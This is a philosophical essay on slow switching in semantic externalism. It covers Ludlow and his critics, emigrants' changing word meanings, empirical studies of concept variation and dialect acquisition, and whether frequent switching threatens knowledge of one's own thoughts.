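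Lassiter's view implies that length of stay matters only indirectly, though Lassiter does not apply it to emigrants. If Ruth lived in Philadelphia for ten years but thought of herself as English throughout, and sided with English speakers about what counts as a sycamore, she would not have switched. A newcomer eager to become American might switch within weeks.

Short visits are more complicated, because Lassiter allows one person to belong to several communities and to switch between them depending on whom they are talking to. He does this himself with "tea", which for some New Zealanders means dinner. On her third day, Ruth might ask a park ranger about sycamores, ready to accept whatever he told her about the word. Her word could then apply to American trees in that conversation and to British ones when she phoned her sister that evening. Such changes would be frequent but not slow, and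 they would reverse within hours. They look more like the shifts in Ludlow's microlanguages than like Oscar's switch.

Ruth may also have no settled disposition to follow one country's usage over the other's. If someone explained the difference, she might reasonably decide to follow Americans in America and the English in England. Lassiter accepts that in such cases more than one theory of what a speaker means can be correct, so Ruth's case is partly indeterminate.

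Lassiter's proposal is about language rather than the contents of thoughts, and he doubts that research of this kind will reveal much about the mind. He assumes that people have concepts at least partly independently of the words for them, so someone who accepts a correction changes which concept she attaches to a word. Perhaps, then, Ruth's word "sycamore" has changed its meaning, but she still thinks about the same trees as before. That would not be slow switching, so Ludlow also needs Burge's claim that thoughts depend on the community as words do.

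Each test gives an answer about which trees Ruth means by "sycamore" at each stage:

| Test | After three days | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of her information | British | Unclear | Probably American |
| Remembered samples | A mixture, mostly British | A mixture | Still a mixture, unless she has forgotten Leeds |
| Current surroundings by default | British | Probably American, except in some memories | American, except in some memories and old beliefs |
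| Whom she would defer to | Depends on whom she identifies with | The same | The same |

Suppose a thousand people have made the same move and stayed for ten years. If the main source of a person's information determines what their concept refers to, most of them have switched, except those who knew the British tree well. If a switch requires new samples to displace the old ones, hardly any have switched. Under Goldberg's default, nearly all use the new concept when they talk about the tree outside, but many use the old one when they talk about their childhoods. On Lassiter's proposal, the number depends on how many have come to identify with Americans, which no one could work out from their dates of arrival. The estimates range from almost none to almost all, even though no one disagrees about what these people have seen, said or remembered.

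The tests disagree much less about a thousand people who travel for a long weekend. Only Lassiter's proposal gives them much chance of meaning anything new by their words, and the new meaning would last only as long as a conversation. So large numbers of tourists and business travellers add little to the case for slow switching.

### How fast a switch should be

In *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, Mandik (2010) argues that externalists have trouble explaining why a switch takes as long as it does. He imagines Slow Earth, a version of Twin Earth where almost everything takes a hundred times longer, so what people there call an hour lasts a hundred of our hours. If content depends on surroundings, it is natural to say that they mean something different by "hour" than we do, and that Oscar, who is from Earth, would slowly come to mean what they mean if someone secretly moved him there.

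Mandik then reasons that if a switch takes one year on Twin Earth, it should apparently take a hundred of our years on Slow Earth, which is only one year by the local calendar. He argues that externalists who accept this contradict themselves about which facts determine the content of thoughts about time.

The slower pace is easy enough to explain for "water". A year on either planet includes about the same number of drinks and conversations, and these seem to matter more than the time they take. Evans's and Heal's tests already depend on information and samples rather than dates. Ruth might learn more about American sycamores in one summer with a tree surgeon than in ten years at an office.

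"Hour" is a harder case. The externalist says that the actual length of an hour affects what people on Slow Earth think, even though their lives contain the same sequence of events as ours. If a switch depends only on that sequence, then actual duration affects which concept Oscar acquires but not how much of his life passes before he acquires it. That is odd, but perhaps not contradictory, because what a concept comes to be about and how quickly it changes may depend on different facts.

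So externalists probably don't need to say how many years a switch takes. They can hold that content depends on surroundings and leave the timing vague, just as one can say that children become adults without naming the day. But people who argue about how common switching is need to say more about the timing. If a switch takes a lifetime of contact, few emigrants will ever complete one, and if it takes a few months, most students abroad will. Ludlow has to make it plausible that ordinary stays are long enough, and a critic who says that real switches are rare has to make it plausible that they are too short.

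## Why do critics hold that real switches are rare?

Ludlow's critics, like Ludlow, have no count of real switches. They argue that most of the people he describes would not have switched at all, and that the few who would are too unusual to tell us much about everyone else.

### Visitors who defer by mistake

In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman argues that deferring to local speakers is not enough to change a traveller's concept if he defers only because he doesn't know that their usage differs from his. Suppose Biff, an American, has been in London for a month. He talks about the chicory he ate at home, and a British friend tells him that he must mean endive. Biff knows little about salad, so he gives way. Butler thought that deference of this kind, over a long enough stay, made a traveller a victim of slow switching. Jackman replies that Biff gives way only because he assumes that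 the British and the Americans use the word alike. If his friend had added that Americans use the two names the other way round, Biff would have said that he was right all along.

Jackman allows that Biff might switch if he talked about chicory a good deal in England and no longer did so in America. He is relying here on Evans's theory that a word refers to the main source of the speaker's information. These conditions exclude tourists and most business travellers. They also exclude people who keep going back and forth, since Jackman thinks the reference of their word probably becomes indeterminate.

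Like Biff, Burge's patient defers without knowing that his usage differs from other people's, and externalists rely heavily on his example. But after learning how doctors use "arthritis", the patient would still think he had been wrong about his thigh, whereas Biff, after learning how Americans and Britons use "chicory", would think he had been right about his salad. So an externalist can accept Jackman's objection, which seems correct about short visits, without giving up Burge's example.

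The critics' argument is weaker against people who have settled. After fifteen years in London, Biff may have a British wife and a vegetable garden, and if he learned about the two usages of "chicory", he might say he meant what Londoners call chicory. The student who changes philosophy departments is an even better example. She wants to learn how her new colleagues talk about pragmatism, and if someone explained the difference to her, she would probably say that her recent essays were about pragmatism in their sense. People who join a profession or a church usually want to talk as its members do, and would go on deferring to them after learning the facts. Ludlow's best reply is to rely on people like these rather than on travellers.

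Jackman's point about indeterminacy also supports Ludlow. Biff's word applied to one particular plant when he left Ohio. If, after many flights, nothing settles which plant it applies to, then the content of his thoughts has changed without his noticing. He is hardly in a better position to say what he is thinking than if he had exchanged one concept for its twin.

### Moves that are too quick

The examples of students and professionals face the earlier difficulty that people enter and leave many of their groups within a day, which is too quick for content to change on the usual externalist view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a defender of armchair self-knowledge can therefore deny that such moves are slow switches.

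Ludlow can reply that only the first acquisition of a concept has to be slow. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* gives an example. Suzy grew up partly in Australia, when people there still used "billion" for a million million, and partly in the United States. She belongs equally to both communities and has never known exactly how many a billion is. One summer she reads in an Australian newspaper that the American national debt is $13 billion. That winter, in the United States, she reads that Bill Gates is worth $53 billion. She concludes that Gates could easily pay off the debt, which is nearly 250 times his fortune.

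Each of the traveller's beliefs was true when she formed it, because she deferred to the people around her. She took years to acquire the two concepts, but now she needs only a flight to switch between them. Something similar could happen to a woman who sings in a choir. An hour a week will not change her concepts in a month, but over ten years it comes to about five hundred hours. If she acquires a second concept over those years, she can then switch between the two in the time it takes to cross town.

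This reply works only on the addition account. If Suzy lost her old concept with each switch, she couldn't get it back by boarding a plane. Ludlow defended replacement, so to give this reply he would have to abandon that view and at least part of what he said about memory.

Suzy's mistake may also be less strange than it looks. Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, discusses a similar example from Boghossian. An opera fan named Peter meets Luciano Pavarotti swimming in Lake Taupo. Years later, after an unnoticed move to Twin Earth, he hears Pavarotti's twin sing and infers that this singer once swam in Lake Taupo. Boghossian thinks "Pavarotti" refers to a different man in each premise of this inference. Peter would then reason from true premises to a false conclusion because of an equivocation he could not detect.

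Jackman replies that a person considering an argument is in a single context, and that his word refers to the same thing throughout. An interpreter works out which of the speaker's conflicting beliefs he would keep if he learned of the conflict, then chooses the referent that makes those beliefs true. Which beliefs he would keep can depend on what matters to him at the time. On this view, the name Peter uses refers to the same one of the two men in both premises, so his reasoning is valid but one premise is false.

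On this view Suzy also reasons validly from a false premise. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* objects that a verdict like this abandons externalism, because it lets the way a speaker reasons decide which concept she has. The objection doesn't seem to apply to Jackman's version, because the two candidate meanings of "billion" still come from Suzy's two communities, and her priorities only determine which one she means.

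But changes of content could still be frequent on Jackman's account. He imagines John, who unknowingly moves to Twin Earth at 12 and lives there for forty years. When John reminisces about a freezing swim in Lake Ontario, his word "water" means H2O. If he recalls a swim while deciding whether his family would enjoy a trip to the same spot, the word may well mean XYZ. The content of his thoughts could then change several times in an afternoon. Jackman notes that his view makes vocabulary dynamic, much as Ludlow came to think it is. These changes are too quick to be slow switches, and Jackman denies that they spoil anyone's reasoning.

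### Same brand, different recipe

Butler's cola drinker avoids the difficulties about deference, since people on both sides of the Atlantic use the brand name the same way. Jackman replies in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that Butler treats the name as standing for a chemical kind, when it more plausibly stands for a "corporate kind". On that reading, a drink is Cola-X because of the company that makes it, so the European version still counts even if its formula differs slightly from the American one, and a rival's copy with the same formula does not. The drinker would switch only if an unrelated European company had happened to choose the same name for its own cola.

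Such cases do occur. For example, "Budweiser" is an American lager in the United States and a different company's Czech lager in Germany. But such cases are uncommon, and many drinkers would notice the difference between the two beers.

Jackman's reply seems decisive for cola, and he thinks a similar one would work for Butler's other examples, which were beers, pizzas and flowers. Many beers are brands, and a pizza is defined by how a cook prepares it, so people in Naples and New York can share a concept of pizza despite differences in the dough. Flowers have no manufacturer, so the reply there has to be that a word like "daisy" covers a broad group, and it does not matter if daisies in different countries belong to different species.

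Butler could answer that this leaves the question open, because someone still has to say how broad each word is. Some words are clearly not broad enough. Jackman (2015) mentions "robin", which Britons and Americans use for different birds, and imagines someone who moves permanently from Britain to the United States without knowing this or being able to tell the birds apart. That example depends on a difference in usage, as Biff's does, so it supports Ludlow rather than Butler.

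Jackman also doubts that words for natural kinds switch in the way the Twin Earth story requires. He thinks they are more likely to become more general, so that they apply in both places. People who know about both birds do speak of European robins and American robins, which gives his suggestion some support. If he is right, the emigrant never exchanges one concept for another. But here too her word changes without her noticing, because it now covers the American bird and did not when she left Britain.

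### From one traveller to everyone else

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken argued in 2009 that Biff's case does not support a general claim that such switches are common. Gerken was writing about people who, through no fault of their own, use a single word in two senses when they reason, as Boghossian says Peter does.

There is a large gap between Biff's case and the general claim. To make his mistake, Biff needs a word that two countries use for clearly different things, and he has to know too little about either thing to notice. He has to stay long enough, and talk about chicory often enough, for his concept to change without anyone explaining the difference to him. Then he has to combine something he learned in Ohio with something he learned in London. None of these conditions is strange by itself, but few people will meet all of them for any given word, and most words are less likely than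 "chicory" to cause the mistake.

Ludlow could reply that people know many words. Someone who knows twenty thousand and has switched on one in a thousand has twenty switched concepts, which is a fair number for one person. But they are a tiny proportion of her vocabulary, so she has little reason to worry about "water". Ludlow and his critics could therefore agree about how many switches there are and still disagree about whether to call them common.

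Gerken made an exception for philosophy, where he suggested the risk of equivocation is extraordinarily high. In the literature on self-knowledge, for example, "internalism" can mean a view about what determines the contents of thoughts or a view about what justifies beliefs, and a philosopher can accept one and reject the other. A student who confused them could not discover the mistake by looking at an object, as she might with the name of a plant or bird. This supports Ludlow's example of "pragmatism", though philosophers are a small part of the population. The exception may extend to economists and theologians, who also argue in abstract words that rival schools define differently.

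In *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning* (2013), Struble, another externalist, goes further than Gerken and calls such cases "quite abnormal and complex". His example is someone who doesn't notice that a lookalike species has replaced all the tigers around him. Struble accepts that this person might equivocate without being irrational, but holds that in any normal situation a rational person can avoid equivocating by reasoning alone.

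Gerken's later work also relies on an idea of normal circumstances, as Madison explains in *Epistemic Reasoning and the Mental*, a review of Gerken's 2013 book of the same name. Gerken imagines a traveller who remembers from Earth that some apples are red. On Twin Earth he comes to believe that all "apples" are sweet, though the fruit there only looks like apples. He infers that something is both red and sweet. The argument is invalid because its premises are about different fruits. Gerken thinks it still gives the traveller warrant for the conclusion (roughly, makes it rational to believe), because the same reasoning ability would have produced a valid argument in normal circumstances.

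It is hard to say what makes circumstances normal. Gerken suggests that they are normal only if the thinker is in the kind of surroundings that gave her concepts their content. Madison replies with the case of an astronaut who crashes alone on a planet that has real water, apples and aluminium but has never had people. These surroundings did not give the astronaut's concepts their content, yet he can know that he has found water to drink.

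Ludlow can exploit this difficulty, because calling switches abnormal does not show that they are rare. If "normal" means usual, then the claim that people in normal situations can avoid equivocating is reassuring only if switches are unusual, which Ludlow denies. If it means something like "healthy", abnormal situations might be very common, as tooth decay is. Struble and Gerken may still be right about what reasoning can achieve when nothing has gone wrong.

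### Would internalists have fewer changes to explain?

If switching turned out to be common, one could respond by giving up externalism for internalism, the view that surroundings play no part in determining what a person thinks. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman argues that internalists face a worse version of the same problem, because they must accept even more unnoticed changes than externalists do.

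He tests this on Burge's patient, whom he calls Bert. Externalists say Bert had the concept of arthritis all along and gave up a false belief when his doctor corrected him. Internalists typically say that his concept changed. Before the correction, he was thinking about tharthritis, the broader class of ailments, and his belief that he had it in his thigh was true. Afterwards, he had the same concept of arthritis as his doctor.

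Bert would instead say that he used to think he had arthritis in his thigh and was wrong. On the internalist account, he is mistaken about what he believed an hour ago, though he has forgotten nothing. Jackman points out that Boghossian's argument about memory would then show that Bert, like Oscar, never knew what he was thinking.

People accept corrections about words far more often than they move abroad, and for most words there is someone whose correction they would accept. Jackman adds that the correction need not happen. If a common kind of switch is a relevant alternative for people who have never switched, then for an internalist a common kind of correction is a relevant alternative for people who have never been corrected. Some internalists hold that a concept depends on all the beliefs that involve it, so for them any change in those beliefs may change the concept.

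Internalists could reply, as Akeel Bilgrami suggests, that people who defer think only that they spoke in a way that was hard to understand, not that they believed something false. Jackman seems right that this does not describe most deference. It does sometimes happen, as when an Englishman in America stops calling cookies "biscuits" without thinking he was ever wrong about them. But Bert learned from his doctor that, whatever is wrong with his thigh, it is not arthritis.

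Jackman also considers a second reply, that Bert could work out what he used to think by reflecting on the nature of meaning. If internalism is true, enough philosophy would show him that his old belief was about tharthritis. Jackman answers that people's authority about their own thoughts is immediate and should not depend on long philosophical reflection. That is a fair description of everyday self-knowledge, but the second reply still shows a real difference between Bert and Oscar. Bert would not need to investigate anything outside his own mind to learn what he used to mean, whereas reflection alone would never tell Oscar what he used to mean by "water". Bert also knows exactly when the doctor corrected him, even if he misunderstands what the correction did to his concept, while Oscar noticed nothing that marked his switch.

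So internalists may have to accept more unnoticed changes than externalists, but those changes threaten armchair self-knowledge less. Jackman's argument about why people make these mistakes is better. Oscar is wrong about his past thoughts because he doesn't know that he has moved. After the doctor's explanation, Bert isn't wrong about anything in his surroundings, so internalists have to say that he simply misunderstands his own past thought. That is a reason to prefer the externalist description of Bert, but it doesn't show that switches like Biff's are less frequent.

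Jackman's later view also makes the charge harder to press. He now thinks Bert's word can mean arthritis when Bert consults his doctor and tharthritis when Bert tells his brother that his arthritis is too bad for him to mow the lawn. This is still a form of externalism, because even the second meaning may depend partly on how other people use the word. But an externalist, too, can then say that the content of Bert's thoughts changes between the two conversations without his noticing.

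## What do studies of human language show about differing and shifting meanings?

Ludlow and his critics mostly argue from imagined travellers and a few words. Psychologists and linguists have measured how much people disagree about what common words mean, how usage differs between groups, and how emigrants' speech changes over time. Their results are mainly evidence about differences in meaning and what happens to people who move, and only indirect evidence about completed switches.

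### Disagreement about penguins

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*) recruited 1,799 people in the United States to find out how many versions of an ordinary concept there are. They gave each person one word, which was an animal, such as "finch" or "penguin", for half the participants and an American politician for the other half. Each person then answered 36 questions about similarity, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing.

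For each word, the researchers used a statistical model to group people whose answers followed similar patterns. The model adds another group only if this improves its predictions of the answers enough to justify the extra complexity, and it allows for people sometimes contradicting themselves. With samples of up to a hundred people per word, the researchers found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician.

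Marti and colleagues treat each group as having its own variant of the concept. By that standard, the chance that two random people share a concept is 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. People also seem unaware of how often they differ. On every question, participants guessed how many people out of a hundred would agree with them. They typically guessed about two-thirds, whatever the true figure, unless nearly everyone agreed. Even participants whose answer almost nobody shared expected most people to agree with them.

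In a second experiment, another 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to particular animals or politicians. Nearly all agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. The number of groups was similar to that in the first experiment, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

Ludlow's claim would look modest if all these were differences in what people's words apply to. But two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still use "penguin" for exactly the same birds. The point is even clearer with politicians, since one person may think Richard Nixon was a lot like Donald Trump and another that he was more like Joe Biden, but both are talking about the same man. An externalist will therefore say that most of these participants shared their concepts and differed in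 their opinions.

Marti and colleagues use "concept" in a more psychological sense, for whatever leads people to make such judgements. The differences they found are real in that sense, but Ludlow can't make much use of them, because his argument assumes externalism. The overconfidence is more useful to him, because Biff goes wrong by assuming that Londoners use "chicory" as he does, and people apparently make such assumptions very readily. Still, the participants were predicting other people's judgements of similarity, which is not quite the same as assuming that others apply a word to the same things.

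An older experiment that Marti and colleagues mention comes closer to testing what words apply to. In 1973 the linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different combinations of height and width, and that they disagree more about odd shapes than about typical ones. This difference in application is like the disagreement over whether Ludlow's dissertation counts as a book. Nobody in the experiment used "cup" for what other people call bowls, in the way that Americans use "chicory" for what Britons call endive.

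### One word in 474 communities

Ludlow's argument depends on differences in meaning between groups as well as between individuals. In *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021), Lucy and Bamman looked for such differences on Reddit, a website made up of separate forums for different interests. They sampled 80,000 comments posted in May and June 2019 from each of 474 forums.

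BERT is an early language model that turns each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so occurrences in similar contexts get similar lists. For each of 13,240 common words and other tokens, the researchers grouped 500 occurrences by similarity, treated each group as a sense, and matched the remaining occurrences to the nearest sense. They then compared how often a sense appeared in a forum with how often it appeared on Reddit in general, and expressed the ratio as a score between −1 and 1. A score of zero means that the sense is as common in the forum as on Reddit in general.

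The high scores include many plausible cases. "Python" means a programming language on a forum about computing careers and a spaceship on a forum about the game Elite Dangerous. Watch collectors use "dial" for the face of a watch. Libertarians write "nap" for the non-aggression principle, and people on a ketogenic diet use "flu" for the symptoms they get when they start it.

Lucy and Bamman checked their method against glossaries that members of 57 forums had written, usually for newcomers. About 31% of the glossary words they could score had senses in the top 2% of all scores. So the method picks out many of the words that members regard as local, though it also makes mistakes. On a forum for people who are childless by choice, "spawn" means children, but the method grouped this use with the gaming sense, the creation of characters.

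Most of these words are poor candidates for slow switching. Someone who takes up Elite Dangerous learns a second meaning of "python" and keeps it apart from the programming language, as people do with the two meanings of "bank". A glossary is also evidence that somebody has noticed the difference. "Flu" is a better candidate, because a newcomer to the diet might at first think that other members were catching influenza. But she would probably find out within days, since they would be telling her to expect it and how to treat it.

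A survey of texts is also likely to miss the differences that matter most to Ludlow, because the harder a difference in meaning is for speakers to notice, the less it generally shows in what they write. BERT can separate two senses only if people use them in different contexts, and Britons and Americans presumably write much the same things about chicory, such as that it is bitter and goes in salads. The method would probably assign these remarks to a single sense, even though they are about two plants.

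The study also doesn't give a percentage of words whose meaning varies. The researchers counted a sense as specific to a community if its score was in the top 2%, so the total number of such senses depends on that cutoff. They could still compare communities, and found the most distinctive language in medium-sized forums whose members were active and often talked to one another. This fits Ludlow's picture of professions and hobbies better than one in which every large gathering has its own meanings.

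### What emigrants change

*Making Things Easier* reports Walker's interviews with 19 English people living in Columbus, Ohio, and 21 Americans living in London, who had made almost exactly Biff's journey. Their average age when they moved was about thirty. The English had been in the United States for an average of 15 years and the Americans in England for ten, so most were settled residents.

Participants mostly described changes they had noticed or made on purpose, usually because someone had failed to understand them. Many examples involved pairs of words like "chips" and "fries" or "torch" and "flashlight". One English participant had to ask for vitamins about five times in a New York drugstore before trying the American pronunciation. An American in London recalled bursting into tears outside a pub because nothing on the menu was familiar.

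This gives the critics some support. People who live abroad seem to run into misunderstandings often, and each one is a chance to discover that a word means something else. For example, the two countries use "chips" for different foods, and anyone who orders the wrong one will find out when the plate arrives. But customers learn this way only if they can recognise the mistake. Biff can't, so when he orders chicory and gets a bitter leaf, he eats it without learning that the word has a different meaning there.

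The interviews cannot show how often this happens, because people can describe only the changes they know about. Walker asked whether their accents had changed and which words they had noticed themselves changing. One American said of such changes that "it starts consciously but becomes unconscious", but that describes how a habit forms. A person who deliberately adopted the local word knew at first that there was a difference.

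Ludlow might find better examples in words like "quite", which Walker lists as differing in meaning between Britain and the United States. Britons often use "quite good" as faint praise, while Americans usually mean it more warmly. An American whose British manager calls her report "quite good" may mistake faint praise for something warmer, and neither may ever discover the misunderstanding.

Some participants also resisted change. An English teacher in Ohio would pronounce "tomato" the American way if they had to, but refused to do so with "fast" because they didn't want to pretend to be American. Others feared that their families at home would tease them. If, as Lassiter proposes, a word's meaning depends on whom the speaker identifies with, people like this might spend decades abroad without switching.

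Other researchers have measured vocabulary directly rather than asking people about it. In *Lexical preference in second dialect acquisition in a second language* (2022), people living in Australia named objects that have different names in Australian and American English, such as the vegetable that Australians call a capsicum and Americans call a bell pepper. Native Australians used the most Australian words and Americans the fewest. Americans who had spent a larger share of their lives in Australia used more Australian words.

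The experiment also included native speakers of Russian. Those who had learned American English before moving to Australia used fewer Australian words the longer they had lived in the United States. So a speaker's past surroundings still affect her choice of words after she moves, as one would expect if meaning depended on the main source of a person's information. For Russians who had learned Australian English first, both length of residence and liking Australia affected word choice, which fits Lassiter's emphasis on identification.

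Gnevsheva and Szakay (2025), in *L2 speakers are more flexible than L1 speakers in second dialect acquisition*, compared 27 Americans with 28 Russian speakers of English. About half of each group lived in Australia and the rest in the United States. In both groups, those in Australia had picked up some Australian English. The Russian speakers had changed more in how they read words aloud and recognised words, but not significantly more in how they named pictures. Gnevsheva and Szakay suggest that a second language is less entrenched and that people identify with it less. If the same goes for meanings, a Russian engineer who learned English in Ohio and then moved to London might switch more easily than Biff, the example Ludlow chose.

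However, an American who starts saying "capsicum" has adopted a new word for the same vegetable, whereas slow switching changes the meaning of an old word. The naming experiments show that speakers gradually adapt to the people around them. This makes slow switching more believable, but the experiments don't measure it.

Studies of children have the same limitation. Chambers (1992), in *Dialect Acquisition*, proposed eight principles about how people adapt to a new dialect, based mainly on six young Canadians whose families moved to southern England in 1983 and 1984. *How'd you get that accent?* (2007) follows three children for six years as they shift from Canadian to British English. It tracks the "t" in words like "putting", which Canadians often pronounce like "pudding". The British pronunciation gradually became more frequent, and all three children ended up sounding local.

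New surroundings caused that change gradually, and the researchers could follow it because a "t" is audible in a recording. A word's meaning is harder to observe and may change at a different pace. A child could sound entirely English and still think of the big orange-breasted bird from the garden in Toronto whenever she heard "robin".

### Why a new use of "cup" may not be a new concept

Suppose a researcher ran the missing experiment and showed emigrants the same objects before and after they moved. One participant, Nadia, grew up calling only small vessels with saucers "cups" and anything taller a "mug". Ten years after moving to another English-speaking country, she calls some of the tall ones "cups" too.

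This has at least three possible explanations. She may have changed a belief, if "cup" always applied to tall vessels and she has only now learned that. She may have changed a habit, if she still thinks the tall ones are really mugs but finds it easier to talk like her neighbours, as the English teacher did with the tomatoes. Or she may have changed her concept, so that she was right to exclude the tall vessels before she moved and is right to include them now. The researcher's records would look the same in all three cases.

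If Nadia goes back to her old usage when she phones her mother, she has probably acquired either a habit or a second concept that she uses only abroad. If she says that she used to be wrong about cups, that suggests a change of belief. But someone whose concept had changed without her noticing might say the same thing, because her old usage would now look like a mistake to her.

Externalists have to look beyond Nadia to tell whether she has corrected an error or switched concepts. If people in both countries have always called tall vessels cups, she has corrected an error, much as Burge's patient did about his thigh. If usage differs between the two countries, she may have switched. Internalists would typically say that her concept changed in either case because she now sorts the objects in a new way, provided she does so sincerely and not just to humour her neighbours.

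Biff, by contrast, would do equally badly on a picture test of salad plants in Ohio and in London, so an internalist has no reason to think his concept has changed, but an externalist who accepts Ludlow's argument thinks it has. By externalist standards, then, the experiment could record a large change in someone who has not switched and no change in someone who has.

Differences between speakers are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how people coordinate without having the same concepts, connects variation in what people know about words with Putnam's division of linguistic labor. A botanist and a cook would give very different answers about chicory, but if the cook defers to the botanist, externalists will say they have the same concept. Researchers therefore could not infer from their different answers that they meant different things.

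### Differences, moves and switches

The evidence supports Ludlow best on differences in meaning. It leaves little doubt that groups within one country use common words in their own senses, and that people overestimate how much others see things as they do. The evidence is much weaker for differences that speakers would not notice even after meeting both uses. The two sycamores and the two robins show that such differences exist, but without a count it is unclear whether an ordinary vocabulary contains a few or hundreds.

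Chambers says that regional mobility is commonplace in modern societies, and Walker's participants had stayed long enough for a slow change to take place. There is less reason to think that people often move between groups with very distinctive meanings. Lucy and Bamman counted Reddit users as loyal to a forum if they made at least half their comments there, and found more loyal users in the forums with the most distinctive language. So the people most exposed to unusual meanings may move around least.

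New members may need eight or nine months to learn an online community's ways of using language, according to earlier work by Dong Nguyen and Carolyn Rosé that Lucy and Bamman cite. A student who changes departments typically stays at least that long, but someone who visits a forum for a few weeks does not. Within a forum, Lucy and Bamman found no meaningful link between how much people posted and how likely they were to use the forum's special words. However, their data covered only two months, and people can use a group's words without meaning what the group means by them.

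No study described here records a completed switch. To establish one, a researcher would need to track a person's use of a word from before the move until years after it, check that the person had not noticed the difference, and rely on a theory of which facts fix the word's content. An upper limit would be far easier to find. A researcher could ask Britons who have lived in the United States for ten years whether American robins are the same kind of bird as British ones. Anyone who knows they differ is no longer an unwitting switcher, whatever theory of content is correct. If nine in ten knew, at most one in ten could have an undetected twin concept of a robin. The same question would work for sycamores, chicory and any other word on Ludlow's list.

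## How common must switching be before it threatens self-knowledge?

Even if researchers established that a typical emigrant has a hundred words whose meanings have changed without her noticing, Ludlow's argument would need another step, because he thinks common switching threatens self-knowledge even when the concepts involved have never changed. Gerken (2009), in *Conceptual Equivocation and Epistemic Relevance*, describes this step as an inference from switches being "epistemically prevalent" to their being epistemically relevant. Whether the inference works depends on what we count when we measure how common switches are, and on why a common possibility should matter more to knowledge than a rare one.

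### Counterfeit coins

Ludlow supported the step by comparing concepts to coins. A shopkeeper ordinarily knows that a genuine coin is genuine without testing it. She doesn't know this if forgers have flooded the country with good copies, even on a day when every coin in her till is real. Boghossian had imagined a man with a dime in one town where counterfeits circulate, but Ludlow thought we are all in that man's position with our concepts.

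Butler's principle explains why common counterfeits should matter even where there are none. It says that whatever tends to happen could easily have happened here, and that a person who knows something must be able to rule out whatever could easily have happened here.

Figures on real counterfeits don't help much in deciding how common switching must be to threaten self-knowledge. Robert Matthews Coin Authentication's *Counterfeit Coin Newsletter* reports that almost 1% of the pound coins circulating in Britain were fake when the Royal Mint first found cause for concern, and over 2.5% seven years later. At the later rate, a jar of forty pound coins would contain about one fake on average. If the jar's owner can't tell the difference, it is reasonable to say that she doesn't know that any particular coin is genuine. But it would be odd if she had known this at 1% and stopped knowing it before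 the rate reached 2.5%. If she didn't know it at 1% either, it is hard to see why she would have known it at 0.1%.

Ludlow doesn't need an exact threshold, since few people would say that a shopkeeper knows her coins are genuine when half the coins in circulation are fake. But he does need to show how often concepts switch, and that this is often enough to threaten self-knowledge in the same way.

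### A rate among which words?

With pound coins it is fairly obvious what to count. With concepts it is not, as some invented figures for Biff can show. Suppose he knows 20,000 words, of which 200 mean different things in the United States and Britain. After his years in London, 100 of those 200 have switched without his noticing. The chance of finding a switched word then depends on where one looks:

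| What someone picks | Chance that it includes a switched word |
|---|---|
| Any of Biff's words, at random | 0.5% (100 in 20,000) |
| One of the words that differ between the countries | 50% (100 in 200) |
| One of the words that mean the same in both | 0% |
| A thought using eight words, each drawn independently from all 20,000 | About 4% |

The last figure follows from the 99.5% chance that a single word has not switched. The chance that none of the eight has switched is 0.995 to the eighth power, or about 96%, which leaves about a 4% chance that at least one has. If Biff had a thousand such thoughts a day, about forty of them would contain a switched word.

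People don't think by drawing words at random. Most of Biff's thoughts use a small stock of common words, and if few of these differ between the countries, the true figure for his thoughts would be well below 4%. Words on one subject also tend to occur together, so a thought about chicory is more likely than most to be about endive as well. But even if we knew exactly how Biff used his vocabulary, a critic could still cite the 0.5% and Ludlow the 50%, and both figures would be correct.

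Philosophers who explain knowledge in terms of reliability face a similar difficulty, called the generality problem. *Reliabilism and Privileged Access* (Michaelian 2009) discusses the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, roughly one that tends to produce more true beliefs than false ones. The process behind any belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and whether it counts as reliable can depend on the description. Psychologists have found that people make systematic errors about their own minds, so introspection in general may be unreliable. It could still be reliable about the contents of present thoughts. Michaelian argues that current theories of how people attribute mental states, to themselves and to others, give us reason to describe introspection in a way that makes it reliable. A similar reason for sorting Biff's words one way rather than another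 would help.

If forgers copy only pound coins, the forgeries give nobody a reason to doubt that a penny is real, whatever proportion of all British coins is fake. A shopper can know that she has a penny even if she has never heard which coins the forgers copy, just as Henry can know that he sees a barn without having checked that the district has no barn façades. Similarly, if "spoon" means the same everywhere Biff has lived, the fact that "chicory" doesn't is no reason to deny that he knows what he is thinking when he thinks about spoons. He can't tell by reflection alone which of his words have changed meaning between places, but on the relevant-alternatives view he doesn't need to.

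This means switching threatens Biff's knowledge of only some of his thoughts. He would lack armchair knowledge of thoughts that use any of the 200 words that differ, including the 100 that have not switched, because those could easily have switched. He would still have armchair knowledge of his other thoughts. The chance that an eight-word thought contains at least one of the 200 is about 8%, twice the chance that it contains a word that has switched. So even if Ludlow is right about Biff's salads, Biff could keep most of his knowledge of his own thoughts.

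Any word can come to mean different things in different groups, so Ludlow might object that "spoon" could have been one of the 200. But such differences usually take a community a long time to develop, so it does not follow that "spoon" could *easily* have differed between the two countries by the time Biff moved.

### How easily could it have happened?

Butler treated frequency as a sign of how easily something could have happened, but frequency can be misleading. When fake pounds are common, a bank clerk who opens a sealed bag from the Mint may still know that the coins in it are genuine. Even if a country has only one fake, a shopkeeper with that fake in her till may not know that the coin next to it is genuine. If the threat to self-knowledge depends on how easily a switch could have happened, a count of switches across the population is only rough evidence about any one person.

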